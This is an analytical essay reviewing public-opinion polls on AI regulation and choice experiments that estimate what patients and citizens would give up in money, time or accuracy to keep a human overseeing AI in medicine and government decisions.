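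Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the dominant approaches to regulating AI are systematically misaligned with what citizens want. In their model, the most popular combination is safety rules that governments agree internationally, which people would choose 59% of the time. The least popular, at 41%, is national self-regulation by technology firms to promote innovation, which they consider close to current American policy.

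Other surveys had similar results. In a YouGov survey of seven EU countries, between 55% and 73% of respondents in each country said effective regulation of AI mattered more than encouraging its development. In AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), a survey of 6,961 people in six countries, respondents most often wanted AI regulation to protect human rights, and ranked innovation lower. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely American voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative.

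I think the evidence supports a narrower claim than misalignment.

The ranking shows which aim people prefer when they have to give up nothing for either. Governments that put innovation first usually do so for growth, and people who pick safety in a survey might agree with them if growth were at stake. The innovation proposals stated no amount of money, jobs or growth, so respondents had to guess what they would lose by rejecting one, and their guesses may have ranged from slightly slower chatbots to a recession.

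The wording may also have increased support for safety. "People's safety" refers to the people who benefit, whereas "technological innovation in AI" describes something companies do. AlgoSoc's respondents cared more about protecting economic well-being than about innovation, so a proposal to strengthen people's incomes might have had support closer to that for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to prevent this kind of imbalance by using labels of similar length and describing benefits and risks beforehand.

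Support for regulation tends to fall when a survey mentions its costs. *Public Support for technology regulation* (Kuo and Gallego, 2023) surveyed 3,500 people in each of five EU countries about six policies, such as giving trade unions more say over new technology at work. Some respondents read that a policy could have a drawback, such as slower growth or higher prices, and others read that it could protect workers or small businesses. The drawback lowered support by more than the benefit raised it, and it still had the larger effect when people read about both. *Preferences over AI Regulation* (Gallego and Kuo) tested arguments about AI rules in 2024 in six countries, including China, India and the United States. In most policy areas, mentioning the costs of regulation reduced support more than any other argument did.

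Neither experiment specified how large the costs would be, and an argument against a policy may lower support regardless of its content. But together the experiments make it likely that safety's lead over innovation would shrink if the innovation proposals included a stated gain in growth. These data don't show whether the lead would shrink a little or disappear.

Taken together, people in the seven countries prefer international rules, but the Chinese prefer national ones and Americans show no clear preference, so neither government goes against its own public by regulating nationally. International rules can also take many forms. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv asked 45,135 people in six countries to compare international agreements on AI. Respondents preferred agreements that most countries would join and the United Nations would lead, but this study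 didn't attach a price to the agreements either.

The evidence for a mismatch between public opinion and policy is strongest in countries such as the United States, where the public clearly ranks safety above innovation and Lundgren and Tallberg see policy doing the reverse. Part of the reason may be that influential people have different priorities. The safety effect was 8.5 points smaller among respondents with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among those with none of the three. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, and some of the gap may come from where these people live, since high incomes and high education were most common in the Indian and Chinese samples, where the safety effect was smallest.

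## What American voters choose when safety rules have a stated drawback

The proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment did not mention anything people would lose by putting safety first. The AI Policy Institute, an American research group that polls voters about AI and favours regulating it, says the central questions in its June 2026 survey presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June through opt-in online panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The full wording in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that some questions included a counterargument, but the ones behind the headline results did not.

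### Standards, a ban or no regulation

For the headline results, voters compared three approaches, two at a time:

- No regulation: AI systems face no legal requirements, and users bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- Mandatory standards, which the question called "regulatory guardrails": companies must take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.
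- A ban: building systems more powerful than today's is illegal "for the time being", until research proves that they would be safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Voters therefore put standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. The order is the same among Republicans and Democrats, but Democrats prefer a ban to no regulation by a much wider margin (73% to 11%, compared with 56% to 24% among Republicans).

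The 78% did choose standards over an alternative, but none of the three descriptions mentions anything they would have to give up, such as that regulation could cost money, delay something useful or help China. The standards come with a benefit, protection from bioweapons, while the lack of regulation comes with a drawback, that users take all the blame. The descriptions could also have included a benefit of not regulating, such as faster medical research.

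The results also depend heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no rules specific to AI, 57% chose the ban. When the data centres came with safety rules and help for displaced workers, only 38% chose the identically worded ban, and 47% chose to allow them. Many people who choose the ban in the first question evidently want rules, and the ban is their only way to reject data centres that come without rules.

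### The objections voters read

Other questions in the survey did include objections, always alongside an argument in favour. The table gives the main ones.

| Proposal | Objection | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law requiring safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
| Cybersecurity rules for AI companies | Costly compliance, slower development | 70% | 14% |
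| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Costly legal disputes, leaked secrets | 69% | 14% |
| Focus on safety review rather than rapid development | The need to stay ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% |
| Formal safety review rather than light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower innovation | 68% | 20% |
| Formal safety review (support or oppose) | Red tape, slower innovation, government control over products | 65% | 19% |
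| Government testing of advanced models | Government influence over companies, slower development | 59% | 23% |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | Limits on American AI, foreign influence, unrestricted development in China | 55% | 26% |

Every proposal kept a majority. But we can't calculate how much support any objection removed, because no published question appears both with and without its objection. Comparing different questions doesn't solve this. Required review beat voluntary review by 65% to 22% in a question with no objection, while formal review got 68% in a question that warned of red tape and slower innovation. The three-point difference could easily be chance, and the second question also compared the review to the one for new drugs, which may have reassured people. Support for two of the proposals in the table differed by 12 points even though their questions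 raised nearly the same objection.

The proposal for shared international standards had the least support, and it was the only one where opponents mentioned China. Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had no clear preference between national and international rules, so a general dislike of international rules probably doesn't fully explain the low support. The warning about China may have lowered support, but so may the warning about foreign influence over American companies, which voters read in the same sentence.

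An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, measured the effect of an objection more directly by asking the same question twice. At first, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still preferred limits and 33% wanted development to be as fast as possible, which cut the lead for limits from 47 points to 17. A brief mention of China would probably have a smaller effect in a real debate, where people would also hear about the dangers of racing. The poll also had no comparison group that answered twice without the prompt, and some people may have changed their answer because they thought the pollster expected it.

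In all these questions, the drawback falls on AI companies or the country as a whole. Voters were never told that their own taxes or bills would rise. Companies could pass their compliance costs on to customers through higher prices, but respondents would have had to work that out themselves.

### Agreeing with an off switch

The highest figures in the survey come from three statements about human control, with which voters could agree or disagree:

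| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% |
| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed | 84% | 7% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it | 82% | 8% |

These statements mention no drawback, and they are also prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement regardless of its content. They may want to be polite, or they may be answering quickly and find agreeing easier than thinking of objections. A forced choice avoids this bias because there is no statement to agree with.

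Some simple arithmetic shows how much the bias could matter. If a share a of respondents would agree with anything, and a share t of the others really do agree, then

measured agreement = a + (1 − a) × t.

If a fifth of the sample would agree with anything, the 82% agreement with the third statement would mean that 77.5% of the others agree. For the others to be evenly split, 64% of the sample would have to be agreeing automatically. That is hard to believe, especially since some other statements get less support. In a poll described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, only 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI.

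Acquiescence might still explain part of the gap between these statements and the forced choices, in which 62% to 78% chose standards or safety review over less regulation. But the proposals also differ. An off switch is an emergency power, so people can support it without expecting any product to arrive later, whereas a required review would affect every advanced model before its release. The second statement also combines two claims, so someone who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to look into it has no good answer.

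The AI Policy Institute notes that it did not specify how the off switch would work. An operator could cut the power to a data centre or withdraw customers' access to a model, and governments could require controls in the chips. These measures would have very different costs. If hospitals and banks came to depend on an AI system, shutting it down would also be expensive. Voters who want the switch might disagree about when to use it.

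A neutral pollster found similar support with a different type of question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey by AP-NORC, a joint research centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Eight in ten adults thought the US government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, which the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes as the share who called it extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Since people didn't call every goal important, it is less likely that support for human control results from the use of agree/disagree questions. But they could call several goals important without choosing between them.

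### A pause, supported and chosen

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is based on a survey of 2,000 American adults. In the survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Respondents rated each policy separately, so they could support both, and at least 37% must have, because the two shares add up to 137%. A government would have to choose between slow development and a pause.

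When voters had to choose in the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 21% preferred a ban on more powerful systems to mandatory standards. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because one covered adults in autumn 2025 and the other likely voters in June 2026, and making something illegal sounds harsher than pausing it. Still, many people who support a pause would probably accept strict rules instead.

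Another result from the same survey goes against this reading, because most people remained cautious about the most powerful systems even when they could pick only one answer. The question covered superhuman AI, meaning systems that far exceed the best humans at almost all mental tasks. According to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full results from Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, 64% wanted nobody to develop it without proof that it is safe and controllable, or wanted nobody to develop it at all, with 30% choosing the second position. The total was 57% for AI that only matches human experts.

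A pause could delay medical treatments, and 83% of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. At least 47% must therefore hold that view and also support an immediate pause. Bryson Gillette did not ask whether these people would still want the pause if it delayed a cancer drug by five years. Their answers would have been much better evidence of what they would give up than either rating is.

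Some respondents may have supported whatever they read. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular approach, so at least a few of them supported both.

Both institutes want more regulation. The Future of Life Institute concludes that its results give policymakers "a clear mandate" for independent oversight. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes a lobbyist from the allied AI Policy Network, who says the results are "why we need AI legislation now". Their support for regulation gives the institutes a reason to ask about safety rules in their most attractive form, though it doesn't make the figures false.

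Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes an earlier AI Policy Institute poll that combined mandatory safety measures and approval from a government board before release in a single option. Of 1,228 respondents in January 2025, 73% chose that option, 7% chose no regulation and 20% were unsure. The 73% is close to the 78% in June 2026, when the question did not include the board. People may not mind requiring approval in advance, or they may dislike it but accept it to get the safety measures. Opinion may also have changed between the two polls.

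### When slower progress is part of the deal

In most of the AI Policy Institute's questions with objections, critics or opponents say that regulation would slow innovation. A voter who thinks they are wrong can support the regulation without agreeing to give anything up. Other pollsters have avoided this problem by making the drawback part of the option.

Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly as a result. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development, even if it meant fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on American technological competitiveness and so has no obvious reason to overstate support for slower AI. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, described in The Daily Beast's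 *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid progress.

These are the best results here for the claim that Americans would accept a drawback for safety, but they are weaker than they look. Gallup's question used the phrase "maintaining" rules, which suggests that the rules already exist and that people would lose them, and it didn't specify which rules. It also combined AI safety with data security, so people worried about their bank details had a reason to choose that option. And many people would not regard slower AI as a drawback. In the AP-NORC survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, so a rule that slows it down may offer them both safety and slower development, with no drawback.

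Falling behind China in AI is a better test, because most Americans care about it. In a survey of 2,000 adults for the research organisation RAND, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*) found that 78% rated the importance of safety monitoring for the most capable AI at least six out of ten, and 72% rated American leadership in AI that high. Swartz (2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if they might give China the lead. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, and two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

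People may not expect to face this choice, however. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, respondents generally thought AI development should slow down but not stop, and most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both are possible only if China is also slow, or if the American lead is large enough that the United States could give up some of it and stay ahead. Someone who believes either can choose strict rules without expecting to lose anything to China.

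Most Americans still seem to support AI regulation after hearing the case against it in more detail. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found Americans receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured all five regulatory proposals in the survey.

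### Why a majority is not a price

None of these polls, whether from advocates or neutral organisations, names a tax, a price rise or a treatment that would arrive later by a stated time. Without an amount, a choice in favour of safety rules tells us only that, for this person,

value of the rules > chance of the drawback × size of the drawback.

The respondent fills in both terms on the right, and nobody else sees them. Suppose one voter thinks slower innovation means waiting another year for a better chatbot, and would pay $5 to avoid that. Another fears that a relative will miss out on a new drug, and would pay $5,000 to avoid that. If each is certain that the drawback will happen and still chooses the rules, the poll records the same answer for both, even though the rules are worth more than $5 to the first voter and more than $5,000 to the second.

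The size of the majority also doesn't show how much people care, because a person can prefer safer AI in every forced choice and still vote on other issues, such as the cost of living. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

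The yes/no votes that economists recommend for valuing public goods are also forced choices, so the forced choice itself is not the problem. A pollster could keep the question about mandatory standards and add a yearly cost per household that varies between respondents, or a number of years that people would have to wait for a new cancer treatment.

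## What patients would pay for a clinician who oversees the AI

Unlike the pollsters, health economists have used discrete choice experiments to estimate how much patients value a doctor's check of the AI's work, in dollars, days or minutes.

### An Australian price for a doctor's approval

Lewandowska (2026), in *Valuing Digital Health*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Technology Sydney, asked 533 Australian adults in June 2024 to imagine having radiation therapy for cancer. Each respondent compared 16 pairs of treatment centres that used AI. The centres differed in five features:

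| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | From sometimes missing cancer to making fewer errors than clinicians |
| Oversight | Fully autonomous or assistive |
| Extra fee per visit | A$0, A$35, A$50 or A$100 |
| Wait for treatment (usually 30 days) | From 10 days longer to 15 days shorter |
| Use of patients' data | Images only or health records too, with or without consent |

In the assistive version, "doctors still oversee and approve the treatment recommendations". In the autonomous version, the AI plans and delivers the therapy "all by itself, without needing doctors to step in during the process". The versions therefore differ in more than whether a doctor approves the plan. People who read the second description may imagine being treated by a machine with nobody in charge, and may pay to avoid that rather than to have a doctor approve the plan.

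*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a systematic review by Zhang, Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, lists the highest and lowest willingness to pay from each study it covers. The Australian public would pay the most, $79, for assistive rather than autonomous AI, and the least, $2, for a feature of how the AI uses their data. By this account, the values of better accuracy and a shorter wait fall between those amounts.

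The review gives the $79 in US dollars, but it is probably in Australian dollars. Lewandowska estimated a separate effect for each fee, rather than one coefficient for cost, and drew straight lines between the results. If, to use invented numbers, a fee of A$50 lowers a centre's score by 0.4 and a fee of A$100 lowers it by 0.9, then a feature that adds 0.7 is worth A$80, because 0.7 is three-fifths of the way from 0.4 to 0.9. This method can only find prices up to A$100, the highest fee in the survey. At the exchange rate of the time, US$79 was almost A$120, which is above that limit, while A$79 (a little over US$50) is below it. The review's table has at least one other conversion error, since it lists 24.01 yuan as $3.39 but 0.83 yuan as $0.85.

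Even an extra A$79 to keep the doctors would more than double the average Australian out-of-pocket payment of about A$70, which Lewandowska had in mind when choosing the fees. The fee applies to each visit, so oversight would cost A$1,580 over a course of 20 visits, and respondents probably did not work out that total. Only 14% had ever had a cancer diagnosis, so most had no experience of the treatment either.

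Accuracy mattered most to respondents overall, even though oversight had the highest estimated price. This may be because a ranking of importance compares the best version of a feature with the worst, while a price can apply to a smaller step, such as from an AI that is as accurate as clinicians to one that is more accurate. Or accuracy may have been worth more than A$100, which the method could not price.

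Respondents also differed in ways the average doesn't show. According to *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment* (2026), the journal version of the study, they fell into four groups that weighed cost, speed and ethical considerations differently. Lewandowska found that individuals differed significantly in how much they disliked autonomous AI, but not in how much they disliked an A$100 fee. After each choice between two AI centres, respondents could also say that they would prefer a centre without AI. The $79 is based only on the choices between the AI centres, so it includes the choices of people who wanted neither.

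Lewandowska ran a similar experiment with 82 radiation oncology professionals, using time instead of money. In this experiment, "assistive" meant that a clinician had to verify and sign off the AI's work. The review reports that the professionals would give up 32 minutes of saved time per patient to keep this check, and 111 minutes to avoid an AI that outlines organs less precisely than people do. Oversight was therefore the feature that the public valued most and the professionals valued least. The professionals may expect less of a check than the public does, or they may value it less because they would have to do the checking.

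### Consultations in Hong Kong

*Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations*, an abstract by Yim, Chung and colleagues for a conference in November 2026, describes an experiment with 713 adults in Hong Kong. Respondents chose between consultations with AI, a human clinician or both. The consultations also differed in diagnostic accuracy, waiting time, length, follow-up services and cost.

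Accuracy was again the most influential feature. But people valued an AI-only consultation at US$66.90 to US$157.90 less than one with a human clinician, depending on the medical specialty. Their aversion to AI-only consultations was stronger when the medical risk was higher.

These sums, US$66.90 to US$157.90, compare AI alone with a human alone. People liked the hybrid consultation more than AI alone and less than a human alone, so adding a clinician to the AI is worth something to them, but not the full amount.

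The range of prices also reflects how people felt about the fee. The largest coefficient for dislike of AI-only consultations was about one and a half times the smallest (0.82 compared with 0.56), but the highest price was 2.4 times the lowest. Since each price is the AI coefficient divided by the cost coefficient, the cost coefficient must have varied between specialties too. People may care less about a fee when more is at stake, which would raise what they would pay for a human even if they disliked AI no more.

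Yim and colleagues identified three groups: pragmatic, performance-oriented and AI-averse. The AI-averse group had the highest AI literacy. This makes it less likely that people want a clinician only because they don't understand the technology, though it doesn't prove that learning about AI puts people off.

### The 18.4% in the American study

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), 3,000 American adults imagined going to a clinic where a booth photographed their rash and an AI model gave an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw six pairs of such visits and chose one visit from each pair. All visits cost the same, so the experiment doesn't measure how much patients would pay for a clinician to oversee the AI.

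The paper describes people as 18.4% more likely to choose a visit with a clinician present, but the estimate is a difference of 18.4 percentage points. Because half of the visits had a clinician, people must have chosen about 59% of the visits with one and 41% of those without, a relative difference of 45%. When only one of the two visits had a clinician, about 68% picked it.

The other features had these effects:

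| Feature | Compared with | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| **Clinician present** | **No clinician** | **+18.4** |
| AI trained on representative data | No information | +11.9 |
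| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration | Not approved | +11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | Not certified | +11.1 |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most, which is true over the whole range of performance. But much of this effect comes from avoiding an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which no clinic should be using. Improving the AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than adding a clinician does. If the effects add up, which the researchers did not test, people would choose an AI as good as a general practitioner with a clinician overseeing it over an AI that is better than a specialist but has no clinician.

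The experiment doesn't fully support the headline of the University of Michigan's press release, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*. Every visit involved AI, so respondents couldn't refuse it, and when only one of the two visits included a clinician, about a third chose the one without.

### A second reader, paid for in days

*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of human readers in waiting time instead of money, because breast screening is free in Australia. Two radiologists normally read each scan, and results take about two weeks. The survey asked 802 people aged 40 to 74 to choose between programmes in which AI assisted both radiologists, replaced one of them, decided which scans needed a radiologist (triage), or read the scans alone.

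The average respondent would let AI replace one specialist if results came 10 days sooner. They would accept triage only if results came 21 days sooner, and AI alone only if results came 38 days sooner (1.153 / 0.030, a figure Pearce and colleagues do not report). People wait only 14 days today, so no improvement in speed could make the average respondent accept either triage or AI alone.

A more accurate AI could not make up for the loss of both specialists either. The survey described accuracy as the share of radiologists that the AI outperforms, which ranged from 75% to 100%. Offsetting the loss of one specialist would take an increase of about 14 percentage points (0.300 / 0.022), but offsetting the loss of both would take 52 points, about twice the range in the survey.

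Few people match this average, though. About 40% of the sample cared most about accuracy, and losing both specialists did not significantly affect their choices. Another 42% were strongly against AI, and 18% had concerns about it. People can also decline screening, and Pearce and colleagues estimate that introducing AI in ways they dislike could reduce participation by up to 22%.

### Do the prices agree?

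Zhang and colleagues found 27 studies with choice experiments on AI in health care, eight of which estimated prices in money. Accuracy, which they call effectiveness, was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 medical uses of AI they compared. One study supplied four of those 17. When each study is counted once, accuracy came first in 13 of 27. Cost was the most important feature in four of the 16 studies that included it.

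The review has no separate category for human involvement. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Australian $79 as a payment for "reduced decision uncertainty" and put other prices for a doctor who works with AI under "AI interactions". They list only the highest and lowest price from each study, so the review omits any price for human involvement that fell between the two.

Only two prices in their table measure what people would pay to add a human to an AI service. One is the Australian figure. The other is from a study by Xu and colleagues, in which 203 Chinese tuberculosis patients would pay 23 yuan (US$3.25) to have a service run by AI and a physician instead of AI alone. A third price, from a 2017 survey by Liu and colleagues, measures the reverse. Chinese respondents would pay US$2.24 to add AI to a clinician's diagnosis.

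The studies found that patients would pay to have a human involved, but the Australian price is at least 16 times the Chinese one. Some of this gap must come from differences in income and in the service, which was checking a cancer treatment plan in one case and helping to manage tuberculosis in the other. The fees listed in the surveys may also have influenced what people thought was a reasonable price.

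On average, the studies reported 84% of the items on a standard checklist, with a range of 50% to 100%. Only 14 of the 27 reported how they randomised the survey, and only 15 reported how well their statistical models performed. The checklist measures whether researchers describe what they did, so a high score doesn't mean they did it well. Every study also relied on hypothetical choices.

### What the clinician is for

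People might pay for a clinician because they expect fewer errors, because they want someone to be responsible, or because they would rather deal with a human. To separate the first reason from the other two, an experiment has to hold accuracy fixed while it varies the clinician's role. Most of these experiments appear to do so, but it matters whose accuracy they fix:

| Study | What the human adds | Price | Accuracy held fixed |
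|---|---|---|---|
| Lewandowska, public | Approval of the AI's recommendations | $79 a visit | The AI's |
| Lewandowska, professionals | Verification and sign-off | 32 minutes per patient | The AI's |
| Pearce and colleagues | A second specialist | 10 days | The AI's |
| Bracic and colleagues | Presence during the visit | Not measured | The AI's |
| Yim and colleagues | A human instead of AI | US$67–158 | The consultation's |
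| Xu and colleagues | A physician alongside the AI | US$3.25 | None |

Suppose an AI misses ten cancers in every hundred, and a doctor who reviews its work catches five of those ten. The doctor halves the number of missed cancers without changing the AI's own accuracy. So when a survey holds only the AI's accuracy constant, people who pay for the doctor may be paying entirely for fewer errors.

Only the Hong Kong experiment describes the accuracy of the whole consultation. If respondents believed that description, the US$67 to US$158 has nothing to do with errors, but they may not have believed it. They were more averse to AI in risky cases, which could mean that they still feared a mistake, or that they wanted someone to be accountable for a mistake when the stakes were high.

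Some evidence suggests that people treat the clinician as a safety net. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports an experiment with labels for a medical AI device. Telling participants that a health professional oversees the device raised the odds that they intended to use it by 47% and lowered the odds that they would want a second opinion by 25%. It did not significantly raise their trust in the device's results. Participants seem to have counted the professional as the second opinion, without thinking better of the AI itself.

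If people want a clinician mainly to catch errors, they should be willing to pay less for one as the AI gets better. Lewandowska's experiment could not test this, because she designed it to estimate one average effect for each feature. Bracic and colleagues also report only averages. We would learn more about people's reasons from testing this prediction than from estimating another average price.

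The evidence that patients value responsibility comes from rankings, not prices. In surveys of 1,027 Danes by Ploug and colleagues and 596 people in Singapore by Toh and colleagues, a feature that the review classifies as responsibility ranked first, ahead of accuracy. epocrates' *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026), a summary of a medical journal article, also suggests that patients may be more comfortable with AI if their clinician remains responsible for the final decision. But a clinician who makes the final decision can also correct the AI, so patients get fewer errors as well as accountability. None of the five studies with a responsibility feature listed in the review included a cost, so they can't be used to estimate what people would pay for accountability alone.

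Human contact could explain much of the American result, because the survey said only that a clinician was present, not that the clinician checked the diagnosis. It can hardly explain the Australian screening result, since patients don't normally meet the radiologists who read their scans. Replacing one of the two specialists with AI would also still leave a human to hold responsible, so the most natural reason respondents would wait 10 days longer to keep the second specialist is that they expect fewer errors. They would wait another 28 days to avoid replacing the remaining specialist as well. This longer wait may be due to the loss of the only responsible human, but a first reader also catches more cancers than a second one adds.

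People may also pay to avoid AI itself, even if no clinician loses a role. *Public hesitancy for AI-based detection of neurodegenerative diseases in France* (Rafaï, Davin-Casalena and colleagues) compared a saliva test with an AI analysis of health records among 1,017 French adults. The survey varied error rates and price separately, and people valued the AI test at €36 less than the saliva test. They valued a test at €95 less if a private company gave them the result. The paper interprets both sums as the price of medical privacy. The Hong Kong figures may include a similar discount, because they compare AI with no AI. The Australian $79 is less likely to include one, since both centres used AI and the survey varied the use of data separately.

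Hospitals need to know which of these reasons people have. Bracic and colleagues warn that clinicians have limited ability to oversee medical AI effectively, and that trained clinicians are scarce in the places where AI could expand access to care. A doctor who approves whatever the AI recommends can still talk to patients and take responsibility for the outcome. But that doctor won't catch the AI's mistakes, so patients who pay A$79 a visit for that check don't get it.

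## How much accuracy or saving people trade for a human decision in government

Someone who needs a British visa can only apply to the Home Office, so researchers who study AI in government ask people which system the state should use for everyone. In that choice, keeping officials involved may mean more mistakes or a higher cost per case.

### Visas and parking permits in Britain

*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment from December 2019 with 2,143 people in Britain. Everyone compared five pairs of systems for deciding on work visas and five pairs for parking permits. Each respondent saw one of two versions of the parking scenario. In one, the council gave out permits by location and officials had little discretion. In the other, it gave them out by need and caring responsibilities, and officials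 had a lot of discretion.

In each system, an official processed applications with the help of an algorithm, which made 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the decision. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a system's chance of being chosen. Asterisks mark effects that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Feature | Compared with | Visas | Parking by location | Parking by need |
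|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 90% accurate | 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Algorithm 99% accurate | 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| **Official makes 25% of the decision** | None | +1* | +1* | +4* |
| **Official makes 50% of the decision** | None | +3* | +1* | +1* |
| **Official makes 75% of the decision** | None | +4 | +3* | +1* |
| No appeal | Appeal possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Cost of £100 per application | £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
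| Cost of £1,000 per application | £10 | −20 | – | – |
| No information about the algorithm | Available on request | −3 | −5 | −3 |

Accuracy and cost mattered much more than the official's share of the decision. Horvath and colleagues do not report how much accuracy people would trade for that share, but their results allow a rough estimate. For visas, a 75% share for an official is worth 4 points, and raising accuracy from 80% to 90% is worth 8, so people would give up about 5 percentage points of accuracy for the official's share (4 / 8 × 10). Sampling error in the 4 points alone could put the true trade-off anywhere from about 2 to 8 percentage points of accuracy.

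The same method gives a price of about £45 per visa application, since an extra £90 lowers support by 8 points. It is unclear who would pay this, because the paper lists the cost as paid by the applicant, but in its sample visa question the government pays. If the government pays, a respondent could choose the expensive system without expecting to pay anything personally.

Horvath and colleagues conclude that people preferred more human involvement in two of the three tasks, and wanted to cap it at 25% when officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits. Both claims rely on parking results that are significant only at the 10% level. Only the visa result is significant at the usual 5% level, and the parking results could mean that people didn't care how much of the decision the official made.

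The effects are also much smaller than the 18.4 points that a clinician's presence added in the American study of skin diagnoses. A parking permit matters less than a diagnosis, and most British respondents will never apply for a British visa, but the wording may also have made the effects smaller. No system was fully automatic or fully human. An official processed the application even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision. It is also hard to picture an official making 25% of a decision, and respondents may have skimmed over the phrase, particularly as only 479 of them passed all three attention checks.

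If people want a human involved mainly to catch errors, they should value the human less when the AI is more accurate. Horvath and colleagues' data allow a test of this, which Lewandowska's did not. When the visa algorithm was 99% accurate instead of 80%, the official's 75% share was worth 2 points less, a difference that could easily be chance. In the parking tasks, it was worth no less. But the test is weak, because the official was worth only 4 points to begin with, and a real fall of that size could have gone undetected.

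Involving officials also did not make people more tolerant of other faults, such as secrecy or the lack of an appeal. Horvath and colleagues tested 66 combinations and found one result significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about three. In that one, people minded a £100 parking permit less when an official made most of the decision.

People cared far more about appeals. Removing the right to appeal made a system 9 to 12 points less popular, more than twice the effect of an official's 75% share in any task. The survey didn't specify whether a person would hear the appeal, but if one did, the appeal would also be a form of human oversight. Perhaps people care more about whether anyone can change a decision afterwards than about who makes it first.

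*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) separates these safeguards more clearly in a hiring experiment. The AI decides alone, screens applicants before a human decides, or makes suggestions to a human who decides. The experiment separately varies whether applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the outset and whether a human reviews rejections. In one sample pair, an AI that decides alone wrongly rejects about 10% of qualified applicants, while a human advised by AI wrongly rejects about 30%. Anyone who picks the human in order to get a human decision accepts about 20 more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants. Horvath and colleagues gave only the algorithm's accuracy, so their respondents had to guess how many mistakes the official would make or correct. Hiring differs from government decisions, though, because an applicant can look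 for another employer.

### More trust, less control

An efficient AI system can raise people's trust in the government and still leave them feeling that they have lost control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed about 1,200 people in Britain, who each read three short texts about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail risk assessment. Some texts described how officials do the work today. Others described AI handling routine tasks, with benefits such as greater efficiency. A third version added to the AI description a paragraph about one of three risks: that the state comes to depend on AI, that people can't effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody can see how it reaches them.

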